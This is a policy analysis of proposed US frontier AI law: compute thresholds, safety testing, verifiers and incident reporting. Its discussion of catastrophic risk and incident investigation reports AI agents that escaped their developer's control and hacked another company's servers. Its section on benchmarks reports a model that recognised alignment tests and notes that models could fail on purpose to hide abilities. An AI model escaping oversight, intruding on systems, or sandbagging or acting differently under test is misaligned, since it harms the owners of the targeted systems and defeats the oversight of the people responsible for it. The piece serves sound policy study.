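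The bill's main sponsors both sit on Energy and Commerce, which gives them some influence over the committee. They had less support from Republican leaders. On September 15 House Speaker Mike Johnson, another of the letter's addressees, said of AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". Eight days later the attorneys general told him that the companies could not. President Trump had dismissed the alarm about AI as a "hoax", and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote in the short time available. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries was more supportive and cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing.

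Time has since become a bigger obstacle. Pending bills lapse when the current two-year Congress ends on January 3, 2027, which in early December was about four weeks away. As of September, the FRONTIER Act still needed committee approval, passage by the House and Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Its definitions would still matter then, because sponsors usually reuse text from their earlier bills.

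### Who would fall under the FRONTIER Act

The first test is how much computation a model's training took. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need nearly four months to reach that number. The model must also be general-purpose, so a weather-forecasting system would fall outside the bill however much computation its training took.

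The bill then sorts the companies that train such models into three tiers. Each tier has all the duties of the one below it:

- A *frontier developer* is any company that has trained a frontier model or started to. It must publish a report on each new frontier model when it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, its account of how it limits catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor.
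- A *very large frontier developer* had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also let an independent verification organization assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

The financial tests count a company together with its affiliates, so Google's AI laboratory cannot qualify as a small firm separate from the rest of Alphabet. Spending includes money for training, security and evaluation, however the company records it. Google and Meta would easily qualify as very large if they have trained a frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic very probably would too. A small firm that builds a travel app on OpenAI's model has no obligations under the bill because it has not trained a model itself.

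These tests differ from the June draft's more than the shared language suggests. A laboratory that earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion in three years would not have counted as large under the draft, because its annual revenue is far below $500 million. It would under the FRONTIER Act, because it has earned $90 million over 36 months and passes the spending test. A company that earns $600 million a year but has spent only $400 million on AI development in three years would have counted as large under the draft but would not under the Act. The change is sensible, because a developer's spending on building AI is a better sign of its ambitions than its revenue from selling it.

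But the bill treats a developer as large only if it meets both a revenue test and a spending test, which leaves a gap. A laboratory that raised $20 billion to build superintelligence and sold nothing until it succeeded would stay in the lowest tier because it had no revenue. It would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, and it would have to report on a model only once it released one. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and the commerce secretary could still restrict its work in an emergency. Those are light obligations for a company trying to build what the attorneys general fear most. The sponsors could close the gap by letting spending alone qualify a developer as large.

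A startup that adapts another company's frontier model is harder to classify. The computation behind a modified model includes the original training run, so the startup's version would exceed 10^26 operations even if the startup added very little computation. On one reading, the startup has trained a frontier model and falls in the lowest tier. The sponsors are unlikely to want this, since one of them, Florida Republican Scott Franklin, promised that the bill would focus on a "handful of companies" and leave startups alone.

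The bill covers any company operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which would also seem to include foreign developers, such as a Chinese company that sells Americans access to its model. However, collecting a fine from such a company would be difficult.

### Catastrophic risk and the Hugging Face intrusion

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, this must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Press accounts that mention only deaths make the threshold sound higher than it is, because 51 serious injuries would be enough.

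The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity and information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. It also excludes drops in a company's share value. If a hacked firm lost $2 billion in market value and $10 million in equipment and data, only the $10 million would count.

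The actions of OpenAI's agents in July closely match the conduct the bill describes. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control and broke into another company's servers without meaningful supervision. The bill thus already contains the comparison with human crimes that the attorneys general draw in their letter. However, the harm fell far short of the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, since no one has reported a death, an injury or a loss approaching $1 billion.

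It may still be evidence of a catastrophic *risk*, which the developer has to assess and limit. A model that can break into Hugging Face can perhaps break into a hospital network, where an outage might injure more than 50 patients. The bill lets the developer judge first whether that risk is "foreseeable and material." OpenAI might have answered no in good faith before July, but that answer would be much harder to defend after its own August report, which concluded that autonomous agents can attack well-defended live systems.

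The words "single incident" could also cause disputes. If a swarm of agents, like the swarms OpenAI's agents formed, broke into 1,000 small companies and cost each $2 million, the total would be $2 billion. A developer could argue that these were 1,000 incidents, none of them close to the threshold. A prosecutor would reply that one swarm is one incident, and the definition does not settle which reading is correct.

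The bill's duty to report critical safety incidents, however, covers loss of control of a frontier model, with no minimum amount of harm. The July escape would therefore probably have been reportable even though it was not a catastrophe, but only if the agents were running on a frontier model. The bill covers internal use, so keeping the main attacking model in-house would not have exempted it, but training it with fewer than 10^26 operations would have.

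### The trouble with counting computation

Drafters like computation thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. A high threshold also spares small firms. An FAQ on the June draft from Lori Trahan's office (2026) criticizes a California law on training data for applying to startups and frontier laboratories alike, and presents a focus on the frontier as the remedy.

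This works only while the most dangerous models are also the ones that take the most computation to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given strong reason to doubt that they are. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their computation had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though computation remained perhaps the most important resource for research.

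Since Kaplan wrote "most" and not "all", Anthropic has presumably trained at least one model above the threshold. Under the bill, that would make it a frontier developer, and very probably a very large one. But its framework, its reports on new models and its incident reports would have to cover only its frontier models. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from these requirements, even if it was better at hacking than a rival's model above the threshold. The revenue and spending tests wouldn't change this, because they sort developers into tiers without bringing more models under the law.

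The bill's counting method helps a little because it adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. A developer cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages. If Kaplan's figures leave out some later stages, a few of the Claude models may be frontier models after all.

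Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability for far less computation. The definition does not clearly count the computation used to train the larger model toward the smaller one's total. The larger model would be covered, even if the developer used it only internally, but the smaller model that the public uses might not be.

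Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve could fix much of this, but under the bill only Congress could do that. The new under secretary of commerce who would administer the law may "by regulation increase" the computation, revenue and spending thresholds, and must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes this power as a way to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but raising a threshold can't bring in developers who fall below it.

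It is reasonable to let the threshold rise, because as chips become cheaper, companies with harmless models will also pass 10^26 operations, and an under secretary who couldn't raise it would end up regulating them. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A model as dangerous as one that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take only 7.5 × 10^25 by 2028, and the law wouldn't cover it. The bill requires the under secretary to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account, but allows the threshold to be raised and not lowered.

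The simplest fix would be to let the regulator raise or lower the threshold, although smaller developers would then worry that it could keep extending its own reach. Another would be to cover the most capable models of every very large developer, regardless of the resources used to train them, which puts the burden on companies that can afford it. A law could also regulate models by what they can do, as in the "capability-based" regulation that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wants. Such a law would cover an efficient but dangerous model, but it would depend on someone designing and running tests honestly.

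The statuses in this table are the last ones reported, mostly from September 2026.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Discussion draft of June 4; its frontier part became the FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | In House committees since July 23 | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 training operations, in three tiers |
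| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Pending in the Senate | Advanced AI systems, through an Energy Department testing program |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Young (R), Cantwell (D) | Pending in the Senate | Mainly CAISI, national laboratories and researchers |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | No public text by September 15 | Unknown |
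| Lieu–Moran "kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Pending in the House | Powerful frontier models |
| Trump America AI Act | Blackburn (R) | Draft only, as of March | AI and online platforms |

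## Federal oversight of safety testing and standards

In their first principle, the attorneys general ask Congress to put safety testing of AI models under federal oversight, led by experts in model safety and backed by consistent benchmarks. A safety test might measure how well a model hacks, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people who run it. Developers already run such tests on their own models, and the federal government gets access to some models before their public release. But no federal law specifies which tests a frontier developer must run or what happens if a model does badly.

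The FRONTIER Act would fill part of that gap, but it would not create a common set of benchmarks, which may be the hardest part of the principle to carry out.

### Four kinds of oversight

Federal oversight of testing could take at least four forms, and they ask very different things of a developer.

| What the government does | What the developer does before release | What the developer does after release |
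|---|---|---|
| Sets the tests | Runs the prescribed tests itself and reports the results | Repeats them after major changes to the model |
| Runs the tests | Gives officials access to the unreleased model, probably including a version without its usual safeguards | Gives access again after major changes |
| Supervises private testers | Hires an approved tester and opens its records, systems and staff to it | Keeps the tester on and answers its findings |
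| Can refuse release | Waits for permission | Withdraws the model if the government revokes permission |

The Illinois Attorney General's summary of the letter calls for federal officials to oversee testing and standards, which they could do by supervising private testers. It also calls for consistent benchmarks, so someone with federal authority would have to make sure that OpenAI and Google face comparable tests. The summary leaves open whether officials would run the tests themselves and whether they could block a model's release.

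Some signatories may want that power anyway. The Minnesota Attorney General's announcement adds that development should occur "at an intentional pace", which is hard to guarantee if developers can release whatever they like. Ellison's comparison with aircraft also suggests this, because federal regulators must certify a new airliner's design before it can enter service. But the attorneys general would probably have asked for a licensing regime explicitly if they had wanted one.

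The demand for expert leadership concerns who makes the decisions. A law could create excellent tests and still not meet this demand if it left the decisions to a politician.

### Voluntary testing and the June order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the federal government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. CAISI evaluates models before release, but only when a company agrees. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered it their models since 2024, and many other leading laboratories have since done the same. A commentary in the Washington Examiner describes CAISI as an "early alert system" for the government and the public.

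Both pieces argue that the government should build on this cooperation instead of compelling it. The argument has some merit, because a company may well tell more to testers who cannot punish it. But a company can also withdraw from voluntary testing or hold back its most worrying model. Testing before release also misses models that a company keeps in-house, like the one that led the July attack on Hugging Face.

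The Trump administration once rejected this kind of oversight. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was changing course because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit security flaws. In early June, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

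Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it had created the framework for a workable regime but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, was more worried that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must consider the public's comments.

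Heath's worry soon proved justified. On June 12, before the new arrangement was in place, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to direct Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Anthropic withdrew both until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban on foreign users "chaotic". Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, quoted the view that the episode was further evidence that a more stable regulatory system was needed.

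OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, concluded that this amounts to a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

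The label fairly describes the effect on companies. Anthropic had seen the government take its best models off the market, and any developer that received a "voluntary" request afterwards would have remembered it. But the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licence tolerable to the company that needs one, such as clear requirements and a way to appeal mistakes. Conner could not establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question has a partial answer, since British government testers examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

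When the attorneys general wrote in September, the administration opposed new AI legislation but was already using its existing powers aggressively. A statute would add published rules and a route to court, and the next president could not repeal it alone.

### Testing without a veto

Two leading developers have told Congress what they would accept, and they disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, published on June 2, would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block it. The developer would publish CAISI's findings along with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

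Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as the blueprint. Khan thinks "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory", because an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is in practice a government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a duty to disclose what it finds. Khan considers that workable for most risks, because bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits would restrain the company. It is much weaker for catastrophes such as a biological attack, because a court can only award damages after the harm is done.

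The deadline makes this worse because CAISI is most likely to miss it when many powerful models arrive at once, which is when the public most needs the evaluations. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension in such cases, so that a backlog would delay a release instead of leading to automatic approval.

Disclosure may be more useful than Khan suggests. A company that released a model despite a published federal warning would give evidence to anyone who later sued it, including the attorneys general who signed the letter. That would worry a company with a lot to lose, but one that expected to go bankrupt without the release might ignore it.

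OpenAI's design also has the advantage, as Khan acknowledges, that no single official can stop a company from serving its customers. Anthropic was willing to give up that advantage. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Two days later, the Commerce Department's directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its own models.

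### The FRONTIER Act, step by step

The FRONTIER Act, which uses neither company's design, would require every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework. In it, the developer would name the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, explain how it tests each model against them, and describe how the results affect its decisions about release and internal use. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year.

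The company still chooses its own thresholds and tests. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish the results of its risk assessments, but it can wait until the day of release and does not have to show the model to the government first. For models that it uses only internally, it must send the under secretary a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months. The June executive order focuses on release and does not cover these models.

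An outside auditor checks each year whether the company has followed its framework. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems, though the company may impose security rules, including restrictions on note-taking. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit can catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company can pass easily if those promises are weak, for example because its framework sets very high danger thresholds.

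To solve that problem, very large frontier developers would have to hire independent verification organizations to judge whether the safeguards themselves are adequate. The verifiers would assess internal use as well as public releases. They would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not edit the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or would do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to file an extra report within a week. The under secretary could also order an additional assessment at any time, such as after an incident.

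Together, these rules give the government detailed information about the largest companies, but it is less clear whether a company must make the corrections. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its reports, but leaves it to later regulations to define when correction becomes mandatory. A violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million, which would be a significant loss for a company in the top tier but would not threaten its survival.

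The standard that verifiers would apply is also surprisingly permissive. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 10 percent chance that it will cause a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. Weighing benefits is reasonable, because a model that speeds up medical research may save lives, but the bill sets no upper limit on the risk, and the people who bear it may not be the ones who benefit.

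As a last step, the commerce secretary may issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgment and normally issued after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, so a company could face about 135 days of restriction before the secretary had to make a new finding to renew the order. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

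The FRONTIER Act gives the government power to stop a model, but it allows release unless the government can show an emergency, whereas a licensing law would require the developer to satisfy the government first. At a hearing on a provisional order, the secretary must justify the order. The developer cannot challenge it in court until a final order follows, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The 45 days matter because a rival may release a better model in that time.

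Opponents of such powers worry more about politics than delay. After the June directive, Adam Thierer's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (R Street Institute, 2026) warned about oversight aimed at politically unfavored companies and suggested that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". The James Madison Institute feared that officials would block models until companies made political concessions. A power to refuse release would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, since courts may treat a model's output as speech. It would be more likely to survive if the law set clear criteria and short deadlines.

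The bill would require written reasons for each order and notice to Congress within three days of it. This would be the only procedure by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The exclusivity clause looks like a response to the June export controls, although it might not have prevented them, because the administration could have avoided it by citing a lesser security concern. An official with a weak case for restricting a model would therefore face fewer obstacles than one with a strong case. The sponsors could fix this by extending the clause to any restriction based on a model's capabilities.

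The emergency power is also a poor fit for the attorneys general's demand for expert leadership. The secretary, a politician, must consult the under secretary but may overrule that official. The secretary also appoints the under secretary, for whom the bill requires no particular qualifications. The bill's expert panels would advise only on granting and revoking verifiers' licenses. The bill would come much closer to meeting the demand if it required the under secretary to have a background in model safety and required that official's consent for any emergency order to last beyond the first 45 days.

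### Can benchmarks be consistent?

For a regulator's purposes, a benchmark is consistent if a given score means the same thing for every company's model. The FRONTIER Act doesn't guarantee this, because each organization that applies for a verifier's license proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary decides whether they are adequate. If OpenAI's verifier and Google's used different tests of hacking ability, nobody could compare the results. The sponsors chose this approach because competing verifiers may find better methods than a government office would. The under secretary could still require all verifiers to run certain tests through the rules on minimum requirements for assessments.

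But comparable scores are useful only if they are accurate, and the evidence for their accuracy has weakened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

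The figure means that good behavior in such a test is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere, but it does not show that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when it does not detect a test. Tests of ability suffer less from this problem, because a model that cannot break into a server still cannot do so if it recognizes the test. It could hide an ability by failing on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one.

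Another reason ability is becoming harder to measure is that the tests are becoming too easy for the models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR tracked the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It is now up to 27 hours for the best public models, so testers need tasks for which an expert would take several days just to write a fair comparison, and longer to solve.

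This pace is a problem for a law that relies on scheduled reports and reviews. If it continued, the length of task a model could manage would roughly triple between six-monthly reports and grow about tenfold between annual reviews of the under secretary's minimum requirements. The bill partly addresses this by requiring verifiers to explain how their methods will keep up, and by revoking the license of any verifier whose methods have become obsolete. But replacing old tests makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Regulators would have to run both sets of tests for a while, which costs more.

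Khan notes that there is no accepted test for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI work out the measurements with developers. Khan objects that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could enforce the industry's own standards. Some cooperation is unavoidable, because most of the people who understand these systems work for the companies. Khan would have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to check them and keep the final say over them.

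Whether to keep safety tests secret is a similar dilemma. Developers can train their models on a public test until the score means little, but they have to guess what the law requires if the test is secret. The June order relies on classified benchmarking. The publication Tech Policy Press proposes keeping the attack tests classified but publishing the criteria that decide which models the government will review. That seems sensible, since developers need to know whether their models will be reviewed and what the review covers, but not the specific tests.

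The first principle still holds, because a standard doesn't have to be a score. A law could instead prescribe how developers test and what outsiders may see. It could require that testers get the model without its safeguards, enough time to work, and the records of how the company trained it. Such rules stay useful even if the model recognizes the test, and an inspector can check whether developers follow them. For example, OpenAI's monitoring software was not on during dangerous tests before the Hugging Face attack. A rule requiring it would have been simple to write, and it would have been simple to prove that a company had broken it.

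The FRONTIER Act already tends toward this approach. A verifier may demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and must report any limits the company placed on the verifier's work. But a company can obey every process rule and still build something dangerous, so regulators would still need scores. They could treat a bad score as a reason to stop and a good one as a reason to keep investigating. If that is what the attorneys general mean by "backed by" benchmarks, their wording is more defensible than it first seems.

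### Staff, auditors and cost

The most practical objection is that the government lacks the staff. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that a former Biden administration adviser complained to Politico in June of "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". Khan estimates that the June draft of the Great American AI Act implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. Running a finished model through tests is fairly cheap, so the main difficulty would be paying experts who could earn far more at the companies they evaluate. Hiring them from those companies also creates conflicts of interest, which CAISI would need rules to manage.

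The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI. It gives the work to the new under secretary, who would have to write three sets of rules in the first 180 days. The only funding it provides for the office is a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. Private verifiers would do most of the testing, but this might take years to begin, since the duty to hire a verifier starts only after the under secretary has licensed one with room for a client. If no organization qualified, the largest developers would never have to undergo verification.

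Supporters can reply that few companies are involved. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If all five were in the top tier, the six-monthly rule would produce ten reports a year, which even a modest office could read closely. Khan also asks why Congress should build a private industry to inspect five companies. Private assessors make sense when there are more inspections than the government can handle, but officials could do this few themselves, perhaps sooner and with closer access to the classified information that some tests require.

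Government testing would also avoid the second objection, that a developer hires and pays its own auditors. An auditor that depends on a client's fee has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that receives a harsh report can switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. The bill forbids a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other and bans payments that depend on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report annually on whether they were independent enough. A verifier could also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

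These are decent protections, and the last gives verifiers a selfish reason to be strict. However, the bill weakens that incentive by making verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill includes this immunity because a small firm could not survive a billion-dollar claim, and without immunity there might be no verifiers. But none of the rules changes who picks the verifier. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as the usual remedies. The under secretary could assign a verifier to each developer and charge the developer for the work, so the industry would still pay for verification but would not choose its verifiers.

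The industry objects that audits, verifiers and reports add cost and delay, and take up the time of safety staff who would otherwise be making models safer. Khan adds that audits and evaluations could become a barrier to a startup just as it is about to reach the frontier and first become a serious competitor. The bill's spending thresholds address most of these concerns, because a company has to hire a verifier only after it has spent $10 billion.

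For developers, the bill's six-monthly report to a known official, under published rules, is probably a lighter burden than the risk under the current system that a directive will take a company's best product off the market without warning. Axios described the current combination of export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines as a "shadow AI policy", under which companies must deal with personalities and politics as much as with rules. PYMNTS reported that the vetting had left some in the industry wanting a return to Biden-style regulation. The bill would be less attractive to developers if the administration also kept its informal system, which the gap in the exclusivity clause would allow.

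## Government-led investigation of AI incidents

The Illinois Attorney General summarises the second principle as a call for "uniform and transparent government-led incident response with public findings", so that the industry can adapt quickly. Connecticut Daily Intel, working from the letter itself, reported it as a call for government-led investigations. "Incident response" might only mean helping a victim remove an intruder, but findings come from an investigation, which no American law requires for AI incidents.

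A law on accidents can provide for any or all of four steps: the company reports what happened, a government body investigates why, someone publishes the findings, and a court or regulator punishes any lawbreaking. California requires companies to report some AI incidents but does not require a public investigation. In the Hugging Face case, the state sought punishment without a report. A state official said in August that the hack fell outside the reporting rule. By mid-November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued OpenAI on the ground that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

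### What a developer would have to do

A full version of the principle would require a developer to notice an incident, keep the evidence, report the incident, give investigators access to its records and staff, and accept a published account that it did not write.

Reporting laws tend to assume that companies will notice incidents. If the deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, a company that doesn't look for incidents has an advantage over one that does. OpenAI had software that could have caught its agents in July but did not run it on those tests. It has since asked California to close this gap, although it once opposed the state's law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor frontier models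 during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

Evidence of an AI incident is also easier to lose than evidence of a plane crash, because a routine repair can wipe a computer log. OpenAI erased its agents' first message board this way, before anyone outside the company knew the board existed. A law could require developers to copy an affected system before repairing it, with an exception for emergencies in which the agents are still out of control.

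How much an investigator can find depends on the records and time available. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts and a week to work, which was generous for a company under no obligation to do so. A government investigator with subpoena power would choose the records and set the timetable itself.

Publication matters because companies tend to release bad news in stages. After OpenAI's July 21 statement, its staff described the agents' message boards at a Las Vegas security conference in August, Fortune (2026) reported, and the German wiki became public only in September. Readers of the July statement alone could not have known how much was missing.

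### Two American models

The obvious model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and many serious rail, road and marine accidents. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, then separated it in 1975 so that it would not answer to a regulator it might have to criticize. Its five members serve fixed terms, no more than three may belong to the same party, and the statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection is weaker in practice. President Trump removed a Democratic member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

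The board can subpoena records and take custody of wreckage, but it cannot fine anyone or write a rule. It publishes its view of the probable cause and recommends changes. Having no power to punish probably helps it investigate. Airlines and manufacturers lend their engineers to its investigations, and nobody can use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do the same for major cyberattacks. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in early 2022. Its members were officials and industry experts with other jobs, some at companies the board might have to review. It had no subpoena power and depended on companies' cooperation.

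Even so, the board was blunt in 2024, when it concluded that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft also corrected a public statement about the cause of the intrusion after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The attorneys general make a similar complaint about OpenAI, and the Microsoft episode suggests that an official body can get a company to correct the record by asking persistently.

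In January 2025, as the new administration took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telecommunications companies, and never published its findings. It had been independent only as long as the department allowed it to be. An AI board created by executive order could be dismissed the same way, so the attorneys general are right to want one created by statute.

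An AI board would need to work faster than the NTSB, though. The NTSB's final reports commonly take a year or more, and by then developers might have retired the models involved. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary account of the facts within about a month, and an AI board could put most of its effort into that kind of report. The board would also have to choose which cases to investigate, since agents may escape far more often than airliners crash.

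### What counts as a critical safety incident

Three states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. Their definitions are almost identical. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

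- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

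The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) contain the same four categories. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, confirms that the enacted Illinois law kept them.

The FRONTIER Act has the same four categories, but the U.S. House of Representatives text drops the condition of death or injury from the ones on weights and loss of control. Suppose a model escapes and runs for a month on other people's servers without hurting anyone. The bill would require the developer to report this within 72 hours, whereas the state laws would require a report only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described.

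| Law | Deadline for the report | Must a developer report an escape that hurts nobody? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Usually not | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that one occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Usually not | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
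| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Usually not | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Yes | The under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all four give the developer only 24 hours to warn law enforcement or, under the state laws, another suitable authority.

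In the three states, a developer files a short report giving the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. All three exempt these reports from their public-records laws, but they will produce annual summaries of anonymized and aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

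New York has the most room to add requirements without new legislation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows the state's new office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information gathered after an incident.

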